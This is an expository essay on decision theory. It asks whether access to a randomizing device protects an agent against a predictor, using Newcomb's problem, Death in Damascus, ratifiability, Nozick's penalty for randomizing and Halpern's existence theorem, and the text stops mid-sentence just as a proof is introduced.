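# Why Having a Randomizing Device Does Not Guarantee Randomized Choice

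## Predictors, coins and two theories of rational choice

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose when the outcome depends partly on facts outside her control. In most of its problems, those facts are unrelated to her choice. For example, the chance of rain is the same whether or not she packs an umbrella. In a small family of problems, however, a predictor has forecast her choice and arranged the outcome based on that forecast. If the predictor is hostile, an obvious defence is to act on the result of a randomizing device, a source of chance events (such as a coin or a decaying atom) whose outcomes he cannot foresee. This defence can fail because using the device is itself a choice, which he may foresee and punish. How serious this problem is depends on what makes a choice rational, on which there are two competing theories.

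### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem that divides them, naming it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted she would take both. She knows all of this.

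| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor did. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for nearly everyone who takes both.

Each theory tells the agent to maximize expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, so it uses the probability of each state of the world conditional on the act:

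V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here u(A, S) is the value of doing A in state S. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot cause. If the states are facts beyond the act's influence, such as the contents of the box, their probabilities do not vary with the act:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

One event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. When an act is evidence of a good outcome in this way, evidential decision theory (EDT) counts that in the act's favour, while causal decision theory (CDT) ignores it.

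Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Under EDT, one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and both boxes are worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. It does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. For CDT, let p be the probability that the million is already there. One box is worth $1,000,000p and both are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both whatever the value of p. One-boxers object that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who gets the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

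### Death in Damascus

CDT gives a steady answer in Newcomb's problem, but not in a case that *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) borrows from an old story. A man in Damascus knows that Death is due to meet him at midnight. He can stay where he is or go to Aleppo, and he survives only if he and Death end up in different cities. Death is a good predictor and waits in the city where he predicted the man would be.

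Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, so that an act's expected value is the chance of surviving it, and suppose Death's predictions are right 99 percent of the time. If d is the man's probability that Death is in Damascus, CDT values staying there at 1 − d and leaving for Aleppo at d. It therefore recommends whichever city he thinks Death is less likely to be in. Suppose that is Aleppo and he decides to go. His decision is evidence that Death predicted Aleppo, so d drops to 0.01, and his chance of survival is now 1 percent in Aleppo and 99 percent in Damascus. If he turns back, the same thing happens in reverse. EDT does not oscillate like this, but it values each city at only 0.01 and is indifferent between them.

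What both cities lack is ratifiability, a notion that Richard Jeffrey introduced in his work on EDT. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best, by its expected effects, once one is sure of choosing it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made this exact. Let U(B | A) be the expected value of B worked out as CDT works it out, but with the probabilities the agent would have if she were sure of doing A:

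U(B | A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(B, S)

Then A is ratifiable when U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. As Skyrms observes, U(A | A) is the same quantity as EDT's V(A). EDT compares it with V(B), the expected value of B given that B is chosen, while the ratifiability test compares it with what B would be expected to earn given that A is chosen. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is sure of taking one box expects $900,000 from it and would expect $901,000 from taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she is sure of taking both, she expects $101,000 and would expect $100,000 from taking one, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey wanted this result because it brought EDT into line with CDT.

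Neither city is a ratifiable choice for the man in Damascus. If he is sure he will go to one, it scores 0.01 and the other scores 0.99. Ratificationism, the view that a rational choice must be ratifiable, therefore leaves him with no rational choice. Unequal stakes would not change this. Skyrms describes a "Mean Demon" who imposes a loss of 50 if he foresees one act and 100 if he foresees the other, but no loss if he fails to foresee the act. Being sure of either act still makes the other look better.

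### What a coin adds

So far the man has had only pure acts, which he chooses without leaving anything to chance. A mixed act uses a randomizing device to select among pure acts with fixed probabilities, such as going to Damascus if a coin lands heads and to Aleppo if it lands tails. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, insists that the device must be uncorrelated with the state of the world. A coin that tended to land heads whenever Death was in Aleppo would give the man evidence of Death's location, which would make it much more useful to him than a randomizing device.

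Suppose Death can foresee that the man will toss a fair coin but cannot foresee how it will land. Wherever Death waits, the man goes to the other city half the time, so his chance of survival rises from about 0 to 1/2.

The man's chance of survival depends on the odds of his coin. His policy is the rule that determines his act from his situation and possibly the outcome of a device. A policy-reading predictor knows the probability of each act, but not how the device will come out. If Death is such a predictor and waits in the more likely city, a man who goes to Damascus with probability r survives with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is smaller. For a 90:10 coin, that is 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) models a Death who goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. The man then survives with probability 2r(1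 − r), or 0.18 for the 90:10 coin. Against either Death, his best chance of survival is 1/2, which he gets with even odds.

Each row of the table below gives the expected value of each option for a man who is sure of what he will do. The last row assumes the man thinks that Death is equally likely to be in either city when a person decides by tossing a coin.

| If he is sure of | Damascus is worth | Aleppo is worth | The coin is worth |
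|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Aleppo | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Tossing the coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, no option does better than the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists in a wide class of such problems. Here, however, the coin only ties with the alternatives, and the tie depends on the assumption about Death. If the man believed that Death always meets coin-tossers in Damascus, the coin would still give him a 1/2 chance of survival, but he would expect going straight to Aleppo to save him for certain.

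Game theorists know the same pattern from matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a penny at the same moment. One wins both pennies if the sides match, and the other wins both if they differ. If each is good at predicting the other, a player who settles on heads has reason to think her opponent has prepared for heads, and she wishes she had settled on tails. If both toss their pennies instead, neither can gain by switching, so the pair of tosses is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Unlike Death, who only has to make a prediction, the opponent in matching pennies has a stake of his own and faces the same problem she does.

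### The averaging argument

There is a simple argument that none of this can be a reason to toss a coin. Suppose the agent has settled probabilities for the states of the world, and her choice does not alter them. A mixed act that does A with probability r and B otherwise has the expected value

U(mix) = r × U(A) + (1 − r) × U(B)

The value of a mixed act is an average of the values of the pure acts in it, so it is never higher than the best of them. If the man thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Death is in Damascus, then staying is worth 0.3, leaving 0.7 and flipping a fair coin 0.5, so he should leave. Zollman makes the same point by saying that if one option is better, one should do it more often. The coin does as well as the better city only when the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either, and then all his options are worth the same.

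The argument is sound, but the table shows that it applies only within a row, where the coin's value is the average of the two cities' values, as the formula requires. The rise from 0.01 to 0.5 came from moving to a different row, because choosing the coin is different evidence about Death's whereabouts from choosing a city. EDT compares the values on the diagonal, which are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5, and strictly prefers the coin. CDT evaluates all three options with the same beliefs, whatever those are, so it never ranks the coin above the better city and can permit a coin toss but never require one.

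Zollman adds that the coin helps the man by making Death uncertain about where he will go. The man's own uncertainty doesn't help him, and if he could choose a city without Death foreseeing it, he would not need a coin.

In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) accepts the averaging argument and looks for cases where its assumptions fail. He regards one such failure as trivial. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors learns your probabilities before he moves, your choice causes his, and you should play all three at random. Icard sets aside these cases and any in which randomizing itself has advantages or disadvantages, which leaves him two reasons to randomize.

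The simpler of the two is that people run out of time to think. A footballer taking a penalty may have no trustworthy estimate of which way the goalkeeper will dive, because the goalkeeper may have anticipated any estimate he forms. The averaging argument requires settled probabilities, and he has none. A random kick guarantees him even odds of going the other way, and if that is the best option he has found by the time he must shoot, he should take it. Icard includes clever adversaries in general among the things that can prevent an agent from forming sensible probabilities.

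His other reason, limited memory, would hold even for an agent who could think for ever without effort. For example, a driver might face 35 stop signs, each with a 10 percent chance of a watching patrol officer. A ticket costs 20 units, and stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K, because wear on the car compounds. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but she cannot carry it out if she doesn't remember what she did at earlier signs. Her only pure policies are then always to stop, which costs about 28.1, and always to skip, which costs 70. If she instead skips each sign with probability 0.1, her expected cost is about 27.4. Neither a memoryless pure policy nor any average of "always" and "never" can produce this pattern of behaviour.

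Icard gives a similar result for learning. An agent must guess whether a coin lands heads 99 percent or 90 percent of the time, and can remember only her current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99 until the first tail and 90 from then on. It is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 tosses but barely better than chance after 500, because even the 99 percent coin eventually lands tails. A rule that also switches back to 99 with a probability of about 3 percent after each head stays right at least 77 percent of the time.

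Limited memory gives the man in Damascus no reason to flip a coin, since he has one choice to make and nothing to remember. Limited time is a slightly better reason, but even if he thought all day, each city would still look worse once he chose it. His case for the coin depends on the link between his choice and what Death has done. That link can just as easily count against the coin if Death penalizes randomizing, as Nozick's predictor does in Newcomb's problem. Icard leaves out such penalties.

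### Chance and the appearance of chance

To offer this protection, the coin must also be a real randomizing device. A pseudo-random procedure is a deterministic calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a string of results with no visible pattern. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can compute the next result, even though someone who sees only the earlier results may be unable to guess it. If Death knows both, a man who follows the procedure is in effect performing a pure act, and his chance of survival is back at 0.01.

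How good a source of randomness must be therefore depends on who is predicting. Icard remarks that checking whether a clock's second hand shows an odd or even number is random enough for some purposes, while cryptography needs sequences that practically no computer could anticipate. He also cites an experiment by Rapoport and Budescu in which unaided players competing for money produced sequences that passed fairly strict statistical tests. But such tests look for patterns in the output, and Death may have access to the mind that produces it. Bell and colleagues point out that a computer program can act pseudo-randomly while anyone who has read its source code knows the probabilities with which it acts. That reader is a policy-reading predictor only as long as they don't have the seed, which would let them work out each action. An atom that may or may not decay in the next minute is safer,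 since on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics no present fact about it settles whether it will. Death could know everything about the man and his equipment without knowing where the atom will send him, but he could still know whether the man will consult it.

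## The argument that consulting the device is itself a predictable choice

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who profits by predicting which of two boxes a buyer will choose. They write that even if the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, the buyer's decision to consult it "should be just as predictable" as any other deterministic choice.

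A better randomizing device would not help. Even if the agent carries a source of radioactive decay, something about her still determines whether she looks at it and whether she lets the result affect her choice. A predictor who can foresee her other choices may foresee these too, and he can then penalize her for them.

### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent settles whether her act will depend on the device before she learns what the device shows.
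2. She settles this as she settles her other choices, from her situation and her reasons.
3. The predictor can foresee choices that she settles in this way.
4. He can arrange the outcome according to what he foresees.

The first three imply that he can foresee whether she will randomize. Adding the fourth implies that he can make randomizing costly.

The first premise follows from the order of events, since how a coin lands cannot influence the decision to toss it. The claim that the predictor can foresee ordinary choices is part of the problem itself. The man in Damascus wants a coin only because Death can foresee where he would otherwise go, so anyone who recommends the coin to him has already accepted that claim.

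The claim that deciding to use a device is like any other decision is easier to doubt. A predictor can be good at foreseeing some choices and bad at foreseeing others. If Death had learned to predict people by watching them choose between cities, he might not know which of them carry coins. Oesterheld and Conitzer say only that the decision "should be" as predictable, and their argument does not show that every predictor can foresee it. It does show that having a coin does not by itself make the decision to toss it harder to foresee. Someone who claims that a coin always protects its owner therefore has to explain what makes this choice different from others.

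### A formal statement

Let s be the agent's situation, including her beliefs, aims and habits, and let n be the noise, meaning the outcome of the device. Her act is then

a = f(s, n)

where f is her policy. Having a device means that n is available to her. Choosing at random means that f(s, n) varies with n, so that at least two outcomes of the device would lead her to different acts. She can have the device without choosing at random, because a function can ignore one of its inputs.

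With a single coin, the man in Damascus has four possible policies:

| If the coin lands heads | If it lands tails | Does his act vary with the coin? |
|---|---|---|
| Damascus | Damascus | No |
| Aleppo | Aleppo | No |
| Damascus | Aleppo | Yes |
| Aleppo | Damascus | Yes |

If Death knows f and s, he knows which row describes the man. He cannot tell which of the two entries in that row will come true, because that depends on n. But to find out whether the man will randomize, he only has to check whether the two entries differ. The same is true of any device:

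R(s) = 1 if f(s, n) takes more than one value as n varies, and 0 if it does not

R(s) is worked out from all the possible outcomes of the device, so it doesn't depend on the actual outcome. A more unpredictable device therefore makes n harder to predict without making R(s) any harder to predict. Death doesn't need to know the whole of f to predict R(s). A policy-reading predictor knows only the probability of each act, but if any of those probabilities is strictly between 0 and 1, the predictor can tell that the man will randomize.

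*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which a predictor, Demon, has this knowledge and benefits from it. Another player, Chooser, sees how a fair coin lands and says "Up" or "Down". Demon, who can't see the coin, then tries to guess how it landed. Demon has already foreseen what Chooser would say on heads and on tails. If Chooser would say "Up" either way, Demon learns nothing from the word and guesses at random. If Chooser would say "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, Demon can tell from the word how the coin landed. With Weatherson's payoffs, Chooser earns an average of 127 units by always saying "Up" and 42 by letting the word vary with the coin, mainly because a wrong guess after heads earns Chooser 400.

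This coin is not strictly a randomizing device, because the payoffs depend on how it lands. Weatherson also built the game for another purpose, to show that followers of EDT can end up poorer than some causal decision theorists. Still, Demon never sees the coin, and Chooser does worse because Demon knows the word will vary with it.

The noise can come from sources other than a coin. Zollman discusses a version of matching pennies, due to the game theorist John Harsanyi, in which each player's payoffs shift slightly for private reasons, such as a passing mood. Ann may know exactly how Bob's mood determines whether he shows heads or tails, but because she doesn't know his mood, his choice seems random to her. Bob knows his mood and chooses the side he prefers. He never decides to consult anything, so the argument about consulting a coin does not strictly apply to him. The formal version still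 applies, because his act varies with n and anyone who knows f can tell that it does.

### Three decisions left to the agent

A device produces an outcome, such as heads. For that outcome to determine an act, the agent has to decide whether to consult the device, which act to assign to each outcome, and whether to follow the result.

In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) takes the point about consulting the device from Thomas Gataker, whose treatise on drawing lots was published in 1619. For Gataker, using a lottery is an intentional choice to let something unintentional settle the matter. Someone has to make that choice, whether a walker tossing a coin at a fork in a forest path, a divorcing couple tossing one for custody of their children, or a hospital allocating kidneys by lot. Elster says that explaining or justifying a random decision requires studying this higher-order decision to use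 a lottery.

Elster also points out that someone has to match outcomes with acts. This includes setting the odds. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, gives the example of a person who resolves to start writing a paper only if a coin lands heads three times in a row, a 1 in 8 chance. If the man in Damascus has a fair coin, the matching makes no difference, but if his coin is weighted 90:10, it determines the city where Death should look for him.

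Even with a fair device, it matters how outcomes are matched with acts if somebody knows how the device came out. Gataker observed that people often draw lots on events that are past but unknown to them. He inferred that God does not steer the results, because not even God can change the past. Elster replies that God could know the past event and influence how people match outcomes with acts. A human cheat who knew the event could do the same.

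The agent must also decide whether to obey the device. Zollman opens his paper with a scene from the cartoon *Futurama* in which a character guarding a box tosses a coin to decide whether to peek inside. The toss comes up in favor of looking, and she is torn between her duty not to look and her promise to follow the coin. If she would have looked however it landed, then f(s, heads) and f(s, tails) are the same act, and the toss has not randomized her choice.

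This difference can matter when someone is watching. Zollman imagines a judgmental acquaintance who offers a guest a choice between a large cookie and a small one. The acquaintance will think the guest greedy for taking the large one and falsely modest for taking the small one, but will approve if the guest tosses a coin. The guest could toss a coin for show and take the large cookie whatever the result. That would deceive someone who saw only the toss, but not someone who knew the guest's policy.

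The man in Damascus has a more serious reason to think about whether he will obey the coin. Suppose it lands on the side for Aleppo, and he now has to pack, saddle a horse and ride there. Zollman asks whether Death can also foresee these later decisions. If so, Death can find the man as easily as if he had chosen Aleppo without a coin, and he will want to toss again. If Death could read his mind only before the toss, the man can set off with the 1/2 chance of survival he wanted.

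### The regress

An agent might try to make the decision to consult the device unpredictable by leaving it to chance too. Suppose the man decides to toss the first coin only if a second fair coin lands heads, and to stay in Damascus if it lands tails. Death can no longer foresee whether he will toss the first coin, but may foresee his choice to use the second. If the man used a third coin to decide whether to toss the second, Death could foresee his use of the third, and so on without end.

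If n₁ and n₂ are the outcomes of the two coins, the man's act is f(s, n₁, n₂), and the pair of coins is a single device with four possible outcomes. He goes to Aleppo only if the second coin lands heads and the first toss then selects Aleppo, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Tossing two coins in this way is the same as tossing one coin weighted 75:25. Death can still work out that the man's act will depend on the outcome.

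The second coin also lowers the man's chance of survival from 1/2 to 1/4 if Death knows these odds and waits in the more likely city. With ten coins, each tossed only if the one before it landed heads, his chance of reaching Aleppo would be 1 in 1,024. He could keep the odds even by tossing a fair coin on both branches, but then he would be certain to toss one. Some who reply to the argument accept that an agent cannot hide every choice of this kind and ask whether she can hide enough of them to escape a penalty.

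The same regress arises when people decide which outcome to match with which act. Elster notes that another lottery cannot be the general solution, and says that at some stage people must "pick" rather than "choose", meaning that they select an option without a reason to prefer it. This ends the regress of reasons, but the pick may still be predictable. For example, a man with no reason to assign heads to Damascus may habitually name the nearer city first.

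As Shao reports, the philosopher Eugene Chislenko used the regress in 2016 to argue that coins are superfluous. If an agent must choose a coin and assign its sides by some other method, she could have used that method to make the original choice. This does not follow when the opponent is Death. The man needs to hide only his choice of city, and Death can foresee which coin he will toss and what each side will stand for without learning where he will go. The regress therefore does not make the coin useless to him, though it does mean that there is always some decision to rely on chance for Death to foresee.

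### Predictability without determinism

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the decision to consult the coin with other deterministic decisions, but the argument requires only that human choices be predictable, not that they be determined. Suppose an undetermined event in the man's brain gives him a 90 percent chance of tossing the coin and a 10 percent chance of leaving it in his pocket. A predictor who knew this would forecast a toss and be right nine times out of ten. Indeterminism would leave the predictor guessing only if the two outcomes were equally likely and nothing the predictor could observe favoured either.

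A determined choice can still be unpredictable in practice. The state of the man's brain might make his choice inevitable, but that would not help a predictor who could not examine his brain or work out what would follow from its state. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention cases without these obstacles. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can predict its behaviour perfectly, and a person who chooses deterministically could in principle be predicted by building an exact copy of them.

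Predicting people's choices does not require a theory of whether those choices are determined. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that predicts people's moves from their earlier ones. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost, even though its opponents presumably wanted to be unpredictable. The record is evidence about how people choose their moves, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone could predict their decision to use a randomizing device.

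A modest ability to predict may also be enough to do harm. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller whose predictions need only be slightly better than chance for her to extract money from a causal decision theorist who does not randomize, provided that she adjusts the amount in the boxes.

### Unused coins, foreseen coins and punished coins

The claim that a randomizing device does not guarantee a randomized choice can mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. The weakest is that the agent may not use the device. Showing this requires no assumption about predictors. Icard describes access to a coin as enlarging the agent's options from the pure acts to all the probability distributions over them. The agent still has to select one of these, and she may select a pure act. The rock-paper-scissors players could have rolled a die before every move and broken even on average,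 but many evidently did not.

CDT gives an agent no reason to toss a coin, since it at most permits her to do so when the pure acts tie. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that she can break such ties another way, such as by alphabetical order. If the man in Damascus did this, he would go to Aleppo whenever he thought the two cities equally safe and would never toss his coin.

A stronger claim is that a predictor can foresee whether she will use the device. Even if that is true, she may be no worse off. The man's fair coin saves him half the time even if Death foresees that he will toss it, because Death can wait in only one city. Icard makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who anticipates that you will play at random cannot exploit this. Game theorists who recommend mixed acts usually allow that the opponent may know your mixture, and assume only that this knowledge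 does not help him.

The strongest claim is that the predictor can punish the agent for using the device, which requires him to have powers beyond foresight. Suppose that Death could wait in both cities, and did so whenever he foresaw a coin toss. Tossing a coin would then mean certain death, while choosing either city outright would leave the man a 1 percent chance that Death had made a mistake. The coin would be his worst option, even though Death could not predict how it would land.

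Whether a predictor has such powers depends on the problem. Those who regard randomizing as a general defence must either show that no predictor could have them or explain why problems with such predictors do not count. One reply is that a predictor is unfair if he responds to how an agent chooses when he could respond only to what she chooses. But the idea of a predictor who does this is as old as the published debate about Newcomb's problem.

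### Nozick's footnote

In a footnote to his 1969 paper, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he foresees that the agent will "consciously randomize" her choice. His examples are tossing a coin and making the choice depend on whether the next object one happens to see is blue. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* attributes the rule to Newcomb.

An agent can randomize without any equipment, as the blue object shows. Elster calls such arrangements natural lotteries and takes similar examples from Gataker, who imagined travellers choosing their road by the flight of the next bird or by which way a stranger ahead of them turned. A good predictor might foresee the bird or the blue object, but Nozick's rule only requires him to foresee that the agent will rely on such an event. The word "consciously" makes the rule narrower than the formal definition of randomizing, because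 it excludes an agent whose choice varies with a chance event in her brain that she doesn't know about.

Without a rule of some kind, the problem is incomplete. It says what the predictor does if he foresees one-boxing and what he does if he foresees two-boxing, but if the agent will toss a fair coin, neither forecast can be right more than half the time. A natural way to fill the gap is for him to put the million in the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than not. Suppose he does this and never misjudges an agent's policy. If she takes one box with probability r, and r is greater than 1/2, the box is full and her expected winnings are

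$1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000

She receives the million whichever choice she makes, plus $1,000 if she takes both boxes. Always one-boxing pays $1,000,000, but one-boxing with probability 0.51 pays an expected $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490. Her expected payoff rises as r approaches 1/2 from above, but at exactly 1/2 the box is empty and she can expect only $500, so there is no best policy.

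Nozick's rule removes this loophole. If r lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the agent is consciously randomizing, the box is empty and her expected winnings are (1 − r) × $1,000. The policy that would have earned $1,000,490 now earns $490. Any random policy does worse than taking both boxes, which pays $1,000. The box is empty even when the policy is close to a pure act. An agent who takes one box with a probability of 0.99 can expect $10, while one who is certain to take one box receives $1,000,000.

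The penalty would deter randomizing even if the predictor were barely better than chance at detecting it. Suppose he is right with probability q about whether an agent will randomize, and that he fills the box for a likely one-boxer only if he thinks she will not. An agent who one-boxes outright can expect q × $1,000,000, and one who one-boxes with a probability of 0.51 can expect (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $490. One-boxing outright is better if q exceeds 0.500245.

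A predictor could close the loophole without punishing anyone for randomizing. A reader of an online guide to decision theory co-written by crazy88 (2013) suggested either leaving the box empty for people who rely on chance or filling it in proportion to r, their probability of one-boxing. Under the proportional rule, someone who will toss a fair coin finds half the money. Expected winnings are then r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000, which are highest when r is 1. The table compares the three rules.

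| Probability of taking one box | Full if one-boxing is more likely than not | Nozick's rule | Filled in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.51 | $1,000,490 | $490 | $510,490 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's rule and the proportional rule both make one-boxing without randomizing the most profitable policy, but only Nozick's requires the predictor to penalize randomizing itself. Under the proportional rule, a small change in the agent's probabilities makes only a small change in her expected winnings.

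These figures are the expected winnings of agents with each policy, which EDT uses to compare the policies. Under all three rules, CDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem without using the coin.

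## The view that randomizing restores a stable choice

Ratificationists make the best case for giving the man in Damascus a coin. They require that no alternative look better to a person once he knows what he has chosen. A mixed act, such as letting the coin decide, can meet this requirement when every pure act fails it.

### Why a choice should survive being made

Halpern (2018) reports in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* that Jeffrey, in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, advised an agent to pick whatever will best suit "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". That person knows what she has chosen, so if a predictor has acted on a forecast of her choice, she also knows something about what he did.

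Skyrms shows that CDT endorses a ratifiable act at the moment the agent performs it. Once she is sure of doing an act A, and if she has learned nothing else, her probabilities for the states of the world equal her earlier probabilities conditional on A. If A was ratifiable, it has the best expected effects under those probabilities.

In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper (1986) concludes that an unratifiable act is not safe and so cannot be a rational choice, because committing to it gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational. His rule is to discard every unratifiable option and then choose the remaining option that CDT ranks highest on the agent's current beliefs. He admits that this rule is radical, since it can exclude the option that CDT currently ranks highest overall.

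Skyrms adds that an agent who knows she will maximize expected utility, and knows how she would break any tie, must be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. A is the best act given any piece of information that would lead her to choose it, so it is also the best when she averages over all such information. In a problem without a ratifiable act, therefore, nobody can know both of these things about herself.

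Skyrms's Mean Demon creates such a problem for an agent with only pure acts. He imposes a loss of 50 if he foresees the first act and 100 if he foresees the second. A randomizing device can solve the problem. Suppose the agent uses it to do the first act with probability 2/3, and believes that the demon, foreseeing this, has prepared for that act with probability 2/3 too. Both acts then have an expected loss of about 33 (50 × 2/3 or 100 × 1/3), so she can be sure she will use the device and still find no better option.

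### Mixed acts as equilibrium strategies

Game theorists accepted mixed acts for much the same reason. Rock-paper-scissors has no Nash equilibrium in pure acts, because at least one player could always gain by switching. In 1950 John Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists if the players may randomize. Harper argues that ratificationists are in the same position, so the need for mixed acts is no more an objection to requiring a ratifiable choice than it is to requiring an equilibrium in a game.

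He treats Death in Damascus as a zero-sum game, in which Death gains whatever the man loses, and he takes Death to be a policy-reading predictor. Meeting Death is worth −100 to the man and escaping is worth 0. Tossing a fair coin is still the man's best policy, and with these payoffs it guarantees him an expected value of −50.

Harper then adds 5 to the value of staying in Damascus, because the man could visit his mother. EDT now recommends staying, since being caught in Damascus is worth −95 and being caught in Aleppo −100. Harper still recommends the fair coin, which guarantees −47.5. However, tossing the coin is ratifiable only if the man, once he is sure he will toss it, believes there is a 52.5 percent chance that Death is in Damascus, because the two cities look equally good to him only at that probability.

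The man may not need a coin. Harper borrows a model of deliberation from Skyrms in which an agent's inclinations count as evidence while he is still deciding. If the man leans towards staying, with a probability of 0.6, he takes this as a sign that Death is in Damascus and begins to lean towards Aleppo. His inclinations settle only when he is equally likely to do either. If he must act at that point, Harper says, he has reasoned himself into becoming a chance device. This protects him only if Death cannot foresee which city he will choose.

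Two other cases show more clearly what mixed acts can add. One comes from the philosopher Reed Richter, who used it against CDT. As the blog post *Ah, sh, push it!* describes it, two people in separate rooms each face a button. If both push, each gets 10 euros. If only one pushes, each gets 100, and if neither does, each loses 1,000. Suppose each expects the other to do the same as her. Pushing seems the sensible choice, but someone who is sure both will push would rather not push, so pushing is unratifiable.

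Harper replies that she should push with a probability of about 0.924. If her partner does the same, pushing and not pushing both have an expected value of 16.8 euros, so the mixed act is ratifiable. It also pays better than the 10 euros from pushing for certain. If both push with probability p, each can expect

10p² + 200p(1 − p) − 1,000(1 − p)²

This expression reaches its maximum at the same value of p. No policy is better for two people who are bound to act alike, although this one leaves a chance of about 0.6 percent that neither will push.

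The other case is Skyrms's shell game. An agent may take what is under one of three shells, and a very good predictor has arranged the money:

| He foresaw | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, so a ratificationist without a device has to choose it and gets only ten cents. With a device, she can take shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. If the predictor's forecasts follow the same odds, either shell is worth $73.33, and the mixed act is ratifiable. Harper's rule then ranks the mixed act above shell 1 unless she is already almost certain that the predictor foresaw shell 1.

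As the averaging argument implies, a ratifiable mixed act has the same expected utility as the pure acts it selects from. Gibbard finds this strange in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. If a mixed act is rational because nothing has a higher expected utility, then any move it might select is also rational, as is any other lottery among those moves. Harper's deliberator at least has a reason to keep to even odds, because any drift he notices is evidence in favor of moving back toward them.

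### Halpern's theorem

Harper and Skyrms found ratifiable mixed acts in particular problems. Halpern, a computer scientist, asked when such an act must exist. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may take only one of two boxes, red or blue. An extremely accurate predictor has put $1,000 in the box he predicts she will not take.

Neither box is a ratifiable choice, because if she is sure of taking one, the money is in the other. If she instead takes red with probability α, and the predictor forecasts red with the same probability, the money is in the red box with probability 1 − α and in the blue box with probability α.

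| Probability of taking red | Red is worth | Blue is worth | Her policy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.75 | $250 | $750 | $375 |
| 0.5 | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| 0.25 | $750 | $250 | $375 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

If α is above 1/2, she would do better to take blue outright, and if it is below 1/2, she would do better to take red. When α is exactly 1/2, no other act is better, so taking each box with an even chance is the only ratifiable act.

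Halpern's theorem generalizes this result to any problem with finitely many pure acts and states, on two assumptions. One is that randomizing costs nothing. If a and b are pure acts and s is a state of the world, then

(αa + (1 − α)b)(s) = αa(s) + (1 − α)b(s)

The assumption is that, in each state, the mixed act leads to the outcome of a with probability α and to the outcome of b otherwise. It would fail if, in some state, a and b would each pay $1,000 but tossing a coin to choose between them would pay $0.

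The other assumption is that randomizing is no evidence beyond that of its parts:

P(s | αa + (1 − α)b) = αP(s | a) + (1 − α)P(s | b)

If an agent will do a with probability α and b otherwise, her probability for each state is α times its probability if she does a, plus (1 − α) times its probability if she does b. Halpern describes this by saying that randomizing has no evidential value. This description could mislead, because the theorem requires the mixed act to provide the evidence that a and b provide, weighted by their probabilities. If tossing a coin gave the agent no evidence, and she initially thought the money was 70 percent likely to be in the red box, she would still think so once she was sure she would toss the coin, and would therefore prefer to take the red box outright.

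Under these assumptions, some pure or mixed act is always ratifiable. The proof follows Nash's, and Halpern uses the same tool, a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. It runs as follows:

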